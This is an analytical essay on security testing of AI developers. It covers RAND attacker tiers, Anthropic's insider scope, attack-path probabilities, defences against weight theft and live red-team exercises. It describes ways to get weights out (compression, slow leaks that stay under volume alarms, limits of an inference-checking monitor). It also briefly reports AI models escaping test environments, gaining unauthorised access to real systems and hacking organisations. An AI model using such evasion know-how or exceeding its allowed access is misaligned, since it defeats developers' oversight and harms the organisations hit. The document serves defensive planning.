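The scores for software tampering are harder to interpret. In 2024 an OC1 attacker scored 1 for tampering with code that a developer builds on, but in 2026 software supply-chain attacks scored highly at every tier. The attacks may have become easier, or the yes-or-no question may have raised the score. The published results are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

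The panel was also small. Even if its 20 experts had been a random sample of all experts, and ten of them had answered yes to a question, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way. The sample wasn't random, and the panel had three specialists in human intelligence but only one in supply-chain attacks and one AI researcher, so a different invitation list might have produced a different ranking.

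The experts' backgrounds affected some of their answers. Those from conventional cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the cost, while those from the intelligence community mostly thought them essential against states. The intelligence specialists may have been biased by their profession, or they may have seen attacks that the others had not, and adding more experts would not show which explanation is right. But the concern about human intelligence was too widespread to come from three specialists alone, and the 2024 panel had also agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

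### Insiders in the same tier as crime syndicates

RAND puts lone insiders and criminal syndicates together in OC3, which looks odd. Ding, the Google engineer, had no known budget and no team, so he would rank near the bottom on resources alone.

RAND explains in a note to the definitions that it groups both kinds of attacker in OC3 because robust defence against either takes a comparable level of investment, even though the measures overlap only in part. This grouping is sensible for planning a security budget, but a tester cannot learn from it how an attacker behaves.

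The scores add to the problem because each one reflects the actor in the tier who is best at that technique. At OC3, finding and exploiting a previously unknown software flaw scores 4, presumably because of the syndicates, since an engineer like Ding would have neither the skill nor the need. A tester who builds an insider from the whole OC3 column gets an employee with trusted access who is also an expert hacker with criminal backing. Such a person could exist, but a company that fails to stop them learns little about whether it could stop an ordinary departing engineer.

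A threat-actor profile avoids this problem because it records starting access and resources separately. RAND acknowledges that its single scale is a simplification and defends it as a rough way to compare threats. The scale is probably good enough for a company deciding how much to spend.

### Where Anthropic draws its line

A company that adopts a framework like RAND's still has to decide which attackers it will promise to stop. Anthropic described its choice in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, published in May 2025 with the release of its Claude Opus 4 model. The security half of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a standard for protecting model weights from theft.

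| Attackers that ASL-3 covers | Attackers that it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | State programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and other APT-level attackers |
| Terrorist organisations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing |
| Corporate espionage teams | "Sophisticated" insiders |
| "Basic" insiders | Insiders whom a state has compromised |
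| Broad, untargeted attacks by state-backed groups | |

Anthropic classes insiders as basic or sophisticated by their access, not their skill. A sophisticated insider has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. A basic insider has no such access and can't request it. An engineer as clumsy as Ding would count as sophisticated if his job gave him an account on one of those systems.

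ASL-3 covers fewer attackers than RAND's level 3, despite the similar names. RAND's example of an OC3 insider is a senior member of the research team. Such a person may well be able to request access to the weights, which would put them outside Anthropic's standard. Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A revised footnote then extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was involved.

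Anthropic chose the line out of concern that a person or small group with basic scientific training might use the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It left out targeted state attacks because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would add little to a state's ability to do harm. That reasoning is plausible for a state that keeps the weights it steals, but weaker for an insider, who could sell them or post them online, where such people could get them.

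Despite the exclusion, Anthropic restricts trusted staff's access to the weights. Anyone who needs access must authenticate with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. But it doesn't claim that these measures would stop a determined employee with the right account.

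Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) kept sophisticated insiders and targeted state attacks out of scope. The company now gave a blunter reason, that defending against them would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". In the same month, Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its security commitments. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic now argues that some of its earlier commitments, such as meeting one of RAND's security levels, make sense only if other companies match them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, so a tester should take the scope from that policy and not from the February report.

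The meaning of a red team's result depends on the published scope of Anthropic's ASL-3 promise. If the team succeeds starting with only a basic insider's access, the promise is in doubt. Success from an account that can reach the weights doesn't show that Anthropic broke the promise, though Anthropic would certainly want to know about it.

### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

Anthropic runs Claude in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop their own AI models. Later in 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that this arrangement probably breached Anthropic's own policy.

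Habryka began with Anthropic's promise of protection against corporate espionage teams, which on a plain reading includes any such teams at the three cloud providers. Many of those companies' data centres hold copies of the weights. With a senior executive's backing, an espionage team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and Habryka thought a competent team with that access could extract the weights without too much difficulty. On his argument, Anthropic had promised protection against an attack that it probably could not resist.

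Habryka thought the attack was unlikely. He gave about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Max Hodak, who argued with him on Twitter, thought even this was far too high, because executives would face prison and the company's reputation would never recover. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests for a smaller gain. He also pointed out that Anthropic had promised to withstand certain classes of attacker, whether or not those attackers had a strong motive.

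Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but said he could not discuss particular partners. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the 14 May revision, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the objection.

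That defence works only if employees of Google or Amazon can count as insiders at Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, argued that they can, citing CISA's definition, which includes vendors. He thought the category was natural because people with authorised access pose similar problems whoever employs them. Habryka and the people he had consulted had taken "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, or at most its contractors. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, rather than the 50 to 100 he had expected.

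Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights, and he and Habryka then realised that they meant different kinds of access. The policy refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which a data-centre technician might have, while Karnofsky meant authorised access to the weights themselves. He said that he did not know why the policy used the other wording. Habryka replied that on this narrower reading most cloud executives were not insiders, so they would count as outsiders from a corporate espionage team and the promise would apply to them.

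Each of the three readings gives a different list of insiders:

| Person | Works for the developer | Can reach machines that process the weights | Has authorised access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter at the developer | Insider | Not an insider | Not an insider |
| Engineer who runs the model | Insider | Insider | Insider |
| Technician at the cloud provider | Not an insider | Insider | Probably not an insider |
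| Executive at the cloud provider | Not an insider | Insider, in Habryka's view | Disputed |

RAND's framework is closer to Habryka's usage of "insider", since it describes OC3 insiders as threats "within the organization" and lists vendors with access to information separately, under supply-chain attacks. CISA's definition supports Karnofsky's usage. Both are reasonable for their own purposes, but Anthropic was using the word to set the limits of a promise, so it needed a more exact definition than either. Karnofsky said he would press for a clarification or revision in the next version of the policy.

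The two also disagreed about whether someone with physical access to a machine could extract the weights. Karnofsky guessed that this would be quite difficult for people without authorised access, though he was not confident. Another commenter pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which gives Amazon's own staff no way to access customers' data, and to a review by the security firm NCC Group that found no gaps in that claim. Habryka countered that attackers with physical access have a long history of defeating such protections, and that Anthropic had published a list of improvements that data centres would need. We would learn more from an authorised test on one of these machines than from further argument about the word "insider".

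A shorter comment in the same discussion raises what seems to me a more serious problem. If the exclusion covers many of Anthropic's technical staff, it may also undermine the promise about criminals, who commonly break in by taking over an employee's account and so gain all of that employee's access. A developer cannot really protect its weights from organised crime if it leaves out every attack made through a trusted account, so a test of that promise should include an attack through a hijacked employee account.

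An attacker profile should describe access in detail rather than rely on a label. For example, a red team can act out "a cloud technician who can open the server cabinet but has no login." The usual insider test, which starts with an employee account, would not include this starting point, and neither would the usual outsider test.

### When AI agents supply the labour

RAND's tiers measure an attacker largely by headcount and budget, and AI agents could change how many people and how much money an attack requires. AI labour has already been part of a real attack, the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

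Suppose one person spends $10,000 to rent enough AI agents to do the work of ten experienced hackers for a few months. This operation belongs in OC3, even though its headcount and budget match OC2, because RAND defines each tier by operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" a team of a given size and says that this definition takes precedence over the tier's title. The tiers can therefore remain useful when AI labour is cheap, provided that testers treat the headcount and budget figures as a measure of capability and stop using them to guess who the attacker is.

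The number of attackers in each tier is more likely to become outdated than the tier definitions. A company may have chosen level 2 because it expected many lone hackers and very few syndicates. If lone hackers can now do a syndicate's work, that choice is wrong even though the definitions still hold. RAND's scores would not show this change because each describes a single operation, not how many operations to expect.

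Some of the scores will also become outdated. In 2024 RAND marked seven of the 38 vectors as liable to change very quickly, including social engineering, password guessing and several attacks on AI systems. It did not mark the discovery of new software flaws, even though that is an obvious task for AI agents. The 2026 ratings are newer, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published them in July 2026, 14 months after the workshop. The upper tiers may become outdated more slowly, because AI agents can't easily replace a state's legal cover, its power to intercept communications or the access it has built up over decades.

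The ranking also has no obvious place for an AI agent as the insider. The coding scheme for the 2025 workshop included categories for attacks by AI agents and for theft by a misaligned AI, but neither became one of the 44 vectors. OC3 covers either ten professionals without access or an insider with few resources. If a developer runs thousands of agents on its own code and they turn against it, or someone hijacks them, they could combine an insider's access with the resources of a team much larger than ten.

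## Calculation: turning an attacker profile into a test and reading its result

RAND's experts scored attacks on an average technology company, so a particular developer can learn little from the scores about its own defences. To learn more, the developer can turn a threat-actor profile into a test with a fixed target, starting point, route and end. The calculation behind such a test is short, but one wrong assumption, even a plausible one, can change the answer eightyfold.

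### From a profile to a test plan

The profile based on Ding and Li describes a departing engineer. A cautious developer assumes that such a person would also take model weights if their account allowed it, and tests what would happen.

The plan has to name the asset exactly. "The weights" could mean the finished model or a checkpoint from a week earlier, which may be almost as useful to a thief and less well protected. Suppose the developer chooses the finished model, and the tester starts with the working account of a post-training engineer who can run jobs on the cluster but needs a second person's approval to read the finished weights.

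Anthropic groups attacks on its weights into six vectors, roughly in the order an attacker would use them. The first four are ways of getting in, through employees' devices, suppliers, physical intrusion or cloud services. The fifth is privilege escalation, in which someone with limited access gains more, and the sixth is exfiltration. The engineer is already inside but might still attack a colleague's device to take over their account.

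The next job is to draw an attack-path graph. Each point in the graph is something the attacker holds, such as an account or a readable copy of a file, and each arrow is a step that leads from one point to the next. Frank (2026), in *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI’s Call for Collective Cyber Defense*, describes company networks as dense webs of identities, permissions and trust relationships, in which a setting that looks minor can become dangerous when it connects to several others. (Frank's company develops software that maps such paths.) The engineer's graph is small enough to write as a table, with the defences attached to each step:

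| Step | What the attacker gains | Should stop it | Should reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Find the finished weights | Their location | Limits on who can read internal documents | Log of unusual searches |
| B. Talk a colleague into approving access | Permission to read the weights | The colleague's judgement | Later review of approvals |
| C. Or take over an administrator's account | Permission to read the weights | Physical security keys | Alert about an unfamiliar device |
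| D. Send the file out over the network | A copy outside the company | Limit on outgoing data | Alert about unusual traffic |
| E. Or carry it out on a storage device | A copy outside the company | Block on unapproved devices | Alert when someone connects one |

This graph has four paths, because the engineer can choose between B and C and then between D and E. All four pass through permission to read the weights, which makes it a choke point. A strong defence there protects against every path, while a perfect limit on network traffic would leave two of them open.

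The developer should also decide in advance what counts as success. The testers succeed if a complete dummy file, which stands in for the weights, reaches a machine outside the company. The plan separately records whether the defenders blocked a step, when they first noticed something, and how long they took to cut off access. Otherwise, a company that noticed nothing could claim that it would have caught the engineer the next day.

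The test also needs stop conditions, such as an agreed end date or a tester reaching real customer data. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out similar rules for security evaluations of AI models, which the company wrote after its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during such evaluations. Evaluators should state which targets and actions are allowed, tell the model to stop and report if it escapes from the test environment, and run a monitor that ends the exercise if the model breaks the rules. They should also confirm beforehand that the task is possible. This check is just as useful with human testers, since an attack that fails only because the dummy file was offline is no evidence that the defences work.

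### Multiplying the steps

An attack along one path succeeds only if every step succeeds. If S₁ to Sₙ stand for the success of each step, then

P(attack succeeds) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", so each factor is the chance that an attacker who has completed all the earlier steps will complete the next one. For example, the engineer might have an 80 per cent chance of finding the weights, then a 30 per cent chance of persuading a colleague to approve access, then a 25 per cent chance of getting the file out over the network. Multiplying these gives the whole path a 6 per cent chance of success.

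Replacing these conditional chances with each defence's overall failure rate assumes that the defences fail independently. Under that assumption, if three defences each fail in 10 per cent of attacks, all three fail together in 0.1³ of attacks, or one in a thousand.

Now suppose that one administrator's credential defeats all three defences, and that attackers steal it in 8 per cent of attacks. If each defence still fails in 10 per cent of attacks overall, it must fail in about 2.2 per cent of attacks where the credential is not stolen. The chance that all three fail is then 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022³, or about 8 per cent, which is eighty times the earlier figure.

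Testing the defences one at a time would not distinguish these two situations, because each defence fails in one attack out of ten in both cases. The chain formula gives the right answer because its later factors account for the defences already beaten. An attacker who has beaten one defence probably has the credential, so the next defence fails about 80 per cent of the time and the last one more than 99 per cent.

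This matters for any company that relies on layers of defence. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that none of its measures against sabotage by its own models gave very strong assurance alone, but that together they made it reasonably confident of detecting a model that tried many times. That argument is good to the extent that the measures fail for different reasons. Several of Anthropic's controls reduce the damage from a stolen credential. Privileged cloud accounts require a new login every hour, and sensitive systems reject even valid credentials used from outside approved network locations. Two-person approval also helps, unless the stolen credential lets its holder change the approval system. The developer in our example could test its own defences by giving a tester the administrator's credential and counting how many still work.

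### How long it takes to steal a model

Because weights are such large files, the calculation for step D includes the time needed to transfer them, which is the file's size divided by the speed of the connection. If defenders have the same chance p of noticing the theft each day, a thief who needs T days finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)ᵀ.

Suppose a thief is copying out a one-terabyte model (eight trillion bits) and has a 5 per cent chance of being detected each day. At 100 megabits a second, the transfer takes about 22 hours, and the thief has about a 95 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed. At 1 megabit a second, it takes about 93 days, and the chance of finishing unnoticed falls below 1 per cent.

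This is the reasoning behind Anthropic's limits on outgoing bandwidth. Anthropic's announcement of its ASL-3 protections explains that the limits make the size of the weights an advantage for the defender. Anthropic expects eventually to set them so low that a thief would find it very difficult to finish before being caught, even after compromising much of the company's systems. Most other defences on the engineer's path stop helping once the engineer gets past them, but this one still slows the theft. To set the limits, Anthropic also had to learn what data normally leaves its systems. It called the controls preliminary in 2025, and reports that by August 2026 its computing clusters blocked all outgoing traffic by default.

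A developer can't set the limit below the amount of data it has to send to customers. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size, so a limit alone would delay a thief by about one day. A terabyte a day is 93 megabits a second, almost the same as the faster connection in the illustration. The slower connection may be realistic for a training cluster, which doesn't serve customers, but not for the machines that serve the model.

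One way around this is to compress the customers' text before it leaves the protected machines and unpack it outside. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) set out this idea in detail. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, gave a 25 per cent chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out theft by anyone who did not get past the data centre's physical security, and a 60 per cent chance that they would at least be a useful defence. Rinberg and his co-authors have since compressed chatbot conversations to about 9 per cent of their size, using language models tuned to particular subjects. Rinberg estimates that this would extend the delay from one day to about 11. At a 5 per cent daily chance of detection, the thief would still have a 57 per cent chance of escaping detection.

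### What the thief can do about it

Thieves can use compression too. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that ordinary compression methods are designed to keep a model fast to run, which a thief doesn't need. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues claim that this makes weights 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss.

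The evidence is much better for the lower figure. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then trained it on a billion tokens (word fragments) of text. Its score on a standard knowledge test fell only from 56.5 to 54.9. A model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to about a tenth of its original size, fell from 70.5 to 48.5, but it received much less training after compression. The higher figure relies on a model with 70 billion parameters whose compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but Brown and colleagues did not fully evaluate how well that model worked.

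Here is what compression would do to the one-terabyte illustration, along with one other change:

| Case | Time needed | Daily chance of detection | Thief finishes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 5% | 95% |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 5% | 0.9% |
| 1 megabit a second, file 16 times smaller | 6 days | 5% | 74% |
| 1 megabit a second, file 100 times smaller | 22 hours | 5% | 95% |
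| 1 megabit a second, slow transfer harder to notice | 93 days | 0.05% | 95% |

Compressing the file a hundredfold cancels a hundredfold cut in bandwidth. A dummy file of random numbers can't be compressed, so a test that uses one will make the bandwidth limit look more effective than it is. The testers should either use a real but worthless model or count the attack as a success once a sixteenth of the file has left.

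The last row of the table is more worrying. The original calculation assumes that defenders are as likely to notice a small transfer as a large one. If an alarm responds to the volume of traffic, a thief who sends a hundredth as much each day may be a hundred times less likely to set it off on any given day, and the limit then has no effect on the overall chance of getting caught. Brown and colleagues use the same formula for the thief's chances and acknowledge that it leaves this out. MITRE's *Data Transfer Size Limits*, an entry in its ATT&CK catalogue, lists several real groups and tools that split up stolen files before sending them.

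Slowing a thief down still helps when defenders can detect the theft without monitoring traffic, such as through a monthly review of who has access to what. It also helps because models age, and one that takes two years to steal may be obsolete by the time the thief has it.

Brown and colleagues also tested a way to recognise a stolen model later. In a model's weights, they hid a code that could record the place and time of a theft, and they recovered it without error after further training. This would help victims who can't tell from a rival's product whether a theft took place. But they did not test it against a thief trying to remove the code.

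### Catching a slow leak

A thief who controls the machines that serve a model can hide data in the model's answers to customers, even if the company blocks all other outgoing traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking a random sample of those answers. A separate, trusted machine runs the same prompt through the same model with the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. It should produce nearly the same answer, so a large difference suggests tampering.

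The check can't require a perfect match, because tiny rounding differences between computers sometimes change a word. A thief can hide a little data among those differences. For one model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic could carry stolen data without being flagged. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

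A patient thief might leave too little evidence in any single answer to justify an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a monitor that combines evidence across many answers. Its score starts at 1. Once there is enough evidence to suspect a leak, each suspicious answer multiplies the score by more than 1 and each normal answer multiplies it by slightly less than 1. The monitor raises an alarm at 200. If there is no leak, the score has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitor runs. With an allowance for calibration errors, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1 per cent. This guarantee holds only while the model, its software and the mix of prompts stay the same.

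In tests on four models, the monitor detected every simulated leak by a thief who did not know the random seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Better-informed thieves who leaked more slowly were harder to detect. On one model, the monitor did not detect them within 250 answers at any speed tested, up to about 0.03 bits per token.

At that speed, leaking a terabyte would take roughly 260 trillion tokens. If a developer produces a terabyte of text a day, at about four characters per token, the leak would take almost three years even if every answer carried stolen data. A file 16 times smaller would take a little over two months. But a 256-bit encryption key would need only about 8,400 tokens, or a few long answers. The monitor is therefore much better at protecting weights than small secrets, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge.

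All of this research concerns step D. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief cannot plug in a storage device, and Rinberg and colleagues exclude physical theft. The departing engineer works in the building, so a developer that installed all these defences would still have to test step E.

### What ten failed attacks prove

Suppose the developer runs the engineer's test ten times and every attack fails. The reasoning is the same as for the three known insiders: if p is the true success rate, the chance of ten failures in a row, (1 − p)¹⁰, falls to 5 per cent when p is about 26 per cent. The developer can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, only that such attacks succeed no more than about 26 per cent of the time. In general the ceiling after n failed attacks is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

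| Failed attacks, with no successes | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Few companies could afford 299 red-team exercises, so a test of this kind will rarely show that an attack is very unlikely to work.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the same tester tries the same trick ten times and the same alert colleague refuses each time, the developer learns little more than it would from one attempt. The ceiling applies only to attackers and conditions like those in the test, so it may no longer hold once that colleague moves to another team.

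A developer can use the chain formula to learn more from the same number of attempts by testing steps separately. When every complete attack fails at step B, the test doesn't show whether step D would have held. The developer could instead test three steps ten times each, giving the testers whatever they would have gained from the earlier steps. If all thirty attempts fail, the ceiling for each step is about 34 per cent, using a stricter standard per step to keep the overall confidence at 95 per cent. Multiplying the three ceilings gives about 4 per cent for the whole path, compared with 10 per cent after thirty failed complete attacks. But the testers at each later step must hold everything a successful attacker would hold, including any stolen credential. Otherwise the developer has repeated the mistake of treating its defences as independent.

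Many security teams would reply that they run tests to find and fix faults, not to estimate a success rate, and that a single successful attack is enough for that purpose. Anthropic describes its own red-team exercises as a way to discover oversights in its controls. Frank proposes that company boards measure progress by the number of dangerous paths to important assets that the company has eliminated, which doesn't require probabilities.

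This is a good reply when a test finds something. If the engineer gets the dummy file out through a careless approval, the developer knows what to repair, whether the attack would have worked one time in three or one in thirty. The count of eliminated paths is a less reliable measure of safety. A developer that closes three of the engineer's four paths has made 75 per cent progress by that count, but an engineer who knows about the fourth may be just as likely to succeed as before.

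The reply also doesn't help a developer whose tests find nothing. Such a developer has no fault to fix, only a short run of failed attacks. If it cites that result publicly, for instance to support a promise that its weights are safe from most attackers, it is making a claim about success rates and has to accept the 26 per cent.

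## Authorised attacks on live AI companies

Tests of an AI developer's defences are most realistic when run on the live company, with its real staff, permissions and alarms. AI developers publish little about how they run such tests. The best-documented method comes from European finance, where authorities had to work out how a red team could attack a bank's payment system without interrupting payments.

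### How a TIBER-EU test runs

In TIBER-EU, hired testers attack a financial firm's working systems, using methods chosen from intelligence about the firm's likely attackers. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the European Central Bank's handbook for the scheme, sets this timetable:

| Stage | Length | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Up to 6 months | The firm chooses the systems and targets and hires the testers |
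| Threat intelligence | 4 to 6 weeks | An outside company studies likely attackers and writes scenarios |
| Attack plan | 2 to 3 weeks | The red team turns the scenarios into steps |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks | The red team tries to reach the targets |
| Reports and joint exercises | Up to 10 weeks | Attackers and defenders compare their records |
| Repair plan | Up to 8 weeks, once the authority has assessed the reports | The firm decides what to fix, and who will do it |

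A test with a 12-week attack would take about 65 weeks if the firm used all the time allowed. Most firms run these tests only every three years because of the cost.

The firm appoints a small control team to run the test and keep it secret. The only others who know about the test are senior management, a test manager from the supervising authority, the intelligence company and the red team. Everyone else, including suppliers' staff, belongs to the blue team. The control team includes people at the top of the incident-reporting chain, so if a defender reports a break-in, somebody who knows about the test can stop a colleague from calling the police. The control team can also halt the test at any time.

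The intelligence company's report covers what an attacker could find out about the firm, such as leaked passwords, vulnerable software, employees' posts on social media and ways into the building. It also describes the groups most likely to attack, their motives and their usual methods. The intelligence company uses this material to write at least three complete attack scenarios. Together, these must threaten the confidentiality of information, the integrity of data and the availability of a service. One scenario may go beyond the intelligence and use methods nobody has yet seen.

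The red team then works towards agreed targets, called flags, and may improvise when a route fails. It has less time than a real attacker and has to obey the law, so the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as a working account, when it gets stuck. The control team should not hand over the flag itself or switch off a defence, and the testers must record every leg-up.

That record matters for interpreting the result. If the testers spend a month failing to trick anyone into giving up a password, then receive an account and reach the payment system in two days, the firm has careful staff but weak internal barriers. Reporting only that the red team reached its target would hide both facts.

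The defenders learn about the test after the attack is over. The red team writes up each step of the attack, and the defenders match it with any detections and log entries. In a replay exercise, the two sides then go through the attack together. They may find that no log recorded a step, that a log recorded it but no alarm was raised, as happened with Ding at Google, or that somebody dismissed the alarm. Each of these failures needs a different fix.

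A further session, called purple teaming because it combines the red and blue teams, covers routes that the testers did not take and what they could have done with more time. The ECB made this session compulsory in 2025. The firm receives a certificate that the test followed the rules, not a pass or fail grade. The test manager can refuse the certificate if, for example, someone has broken the test's secrecy.

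### What changes at an AI developer

The ECB allows organisations outside finance to use the framework, and the framework's three required scenarios suit an AI developer well. Stealing weights breaches confidentiality, tampering with a model breaches integrity, and sabotaging a training run makes a service unavailable. These attacks are difficult to test because the red team has to carry them out on systems the company is using.

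When a training run crashes, it restarts from its last checkpoint and loses the work done since. Suppose a run uses 20,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. A tester who crashes it three hours after a checkpoint wastes $120,000, not counting the time engineers spend looking for the fault. The company will be tempted to exclude the training cluster from the test, but the test would then omit one of an attacker's main targets.

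One compromise is to start a small decoy run on the same cluster, with the same permissions and alarms, and let the testers damage the decoy. This tests the access controls fairly but the engineers less so, because they probably watch the company's flagship run much more closely than a minor job.

Tampering requires more careful cleanup at an AI developer than at a bank. TIBER-EU testers must remove any malware they installed and deal with the passwords they captured. At an AI developer, they also have to account for every file they planted, because an example used in training affects the model's weights, and that effect can't simply be deleted. The testers could instead plant a marked, harmless file and count the attack as a success when the file enters the approved dataset, before it is used in training.

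Many training clusters belong to cloud providers, and a developer can't authorise an attack on another company's machines. The ECB's solution is to include the supplier in the test and to write permission for this into contracts. According to Anthropic, its partners must run their own penetration tests. But two companies that each test their own systems can both miss a weakness where the systems connect, so a joint exercise would be more informative.

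AI researchers also have unusually wide access. A researcher may copy a checkpoint, launch hundreds of jobs and read another team's code in an ordinary morning, while a bank clerk would stand out for reading the payment system's code. A red team with a researcher's account can hide in that activity. The company therefore has to record how many innocent people its alarms flag during the test, because investigators may never get to a tester who is flagged along with 200 colleagues.

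Three years is probably too long to wait between tests, because a developer may replace its models, its cluster and many of its staff in that time. Shorter tests after major changes would help, though they could not cover a complete external attack.

Attackers can use AI agents, so a company might want its red team to do the same. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports on voluntary guidance from CISA, the National Security Agency and a centre at the US Commerce Department, written after AI models at several companies had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. The agencies recommend that both humans and AI systems attack a developer's controls before the developer relies on them. But they recommend using AI attackers only where an agent that exceeded the agreed limits could not harm critical systems.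 On a live training cluster, that advice would leave most of the work to people. A live exercise may therefore understate the threat from an attacker who uses hundreds of agents without such limits.

### Playing the insider among real colleagues

The ECB's rules require contracts with testers to forbid bribing, threatening or blackmailing employees. A foreign intelligence service might recruit someone by these methods, but a red team can only assume that the recruitment worked and ask to be given the employee's access (a "leg-up"). The exercise then measures how much damage a recruited employee could do, but not how hard recruiting one would be.

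Someone still has to play the insider, and each option has a drawback:

| Stand-in | What it tests well | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Account of an invented employee | Limits on what an ordinary account can reach | No work history for monitoring software to compare with, and no friends to ask for favours |
| Real employee who agrees to act as a thief | Whether colleagues and alarms notice a change in a familiar person | Has to deceive colleagues and then go on working with them |
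| Tester who gets hired under a cover story | Recruitment checks, and trust built up from nothing | Takes months and raises the most legal problems |

The real employee is the best choice for imitating Ding, because Ding's habits and position made his copying look normal. The invented account is much easier to arrange and is good enough for checking whether a research engineer can reach the finished weights.

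Limited time is a problem for all of these tests. Ding copied more than 500 files in just under 50 weeks, or about ten a week. A tester who has 12 weeks can copy ten a week and stop at about 120 files, or copy all 500 at about 40 a week. The slower pace is better, since 40 files a week may set off an alarm that ten would not, but it doesn't test whether the company would have caught Ding in the other 38 weeks.

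A company can consent to an attack on its own systems, but it cannot so easily consent on behalf of an employee whom a tester tries to talk into approving access. Asking that employee in advance would spoil the test, but the company can tell all staff that such tests happen, without saying when, and give them a way to object. The law on this differs between countries. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say in introducing technology that can monitor employees, and EU data-protection law covers the records a test produces. The ECB calls for a legal analysis before the test, and the red team must set ethical limits on deception in its plan and explain how it will protect people's privacy.

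A blue team that doesn't know about the test may also start to suspect the real person behind the account, so the control team has to decide in advance when it will step in. It might let investigators search records freely but require them to consult a named executive before they question or suspend anyone. That protects the employee but cuts the exercise short. Google missed Ding's earlier uploads even after interviewing him, and a live test that stops before the interview can't reveal that kind of mistake. An employee who volunteers to play the thief could agree beforehand to be interviewed too.

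After a test that uses false requests for access to the weights, the company has to tell staff that they were deceived. If it punishes the colleague who approved a false request, others will learn to hide their mistakes, and the company relies on them to report suspicious behaviour. It makes more sense to report, for example, that two of eight requests were approved than to name who approved them. Some staff will resent the test anyway. But requiring a second person to approve access gives little protection if that person approves everything, and it is hard to see how a company could find that out without making a false request.

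### What AI companies disclose

OpenAI employs SpecterOps, a security firm, to simulate attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) describes the work as continuous and intended to find weaknesses and improve detection and response. SpecterOps' *Introducing GhostWorks* confirms the arrangement. Neither account reports what access the testers started with, how far they got or how soon anyone noticed them.

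SpecterOps also helps OpenAI train its models in security skills. TIBER-EU requires testers to be free of conflicts of interest, so a supervising authority would probably ask how much SpecterOps depends on OpenAI's business. The training work is not evidence that the tests are less rigorous, and a long relationship can also improve testing because testers learn the systems as a patient attacker would.

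In March 2025, OpenAI also raised its top reward for outsiders who report a serious flaw from $20,000 to $100,000. It says that it runs a dedicated insider-risk programme and that US and British government institutes have tested its products for security issues. However, testing the products customers use reveals little about the security of the development pipeline.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it runs its own red-team exercises and also engages outside testers to simulate attacks, both to check that its safeguards work and to find weaknesses it has overlooked. Outside auditors had already suggested important improvements to the design of its controls, though Anthropic did not list them. Its unfinished work included a plan to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to the controls. Most large companies have such exceptions, often because a rule got in the way of somebody's job. A red team that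 plays an insider should ask for a list of the exceptions, since a real insider may already know them.

In 2026, exercises by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found gaps in AI companies' monitoring of their own agents.

OpenAI has published more figures about a different kind of exercise, an emergency search for flaws in its own systems. *The defender's window is closing* reports that the company mobilised more than 250 people across more than 100 service areas and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. The search grew into what OpenAI calls its Defense Factory, in which AI agents look for weaknesses continuously and people review the important changes.

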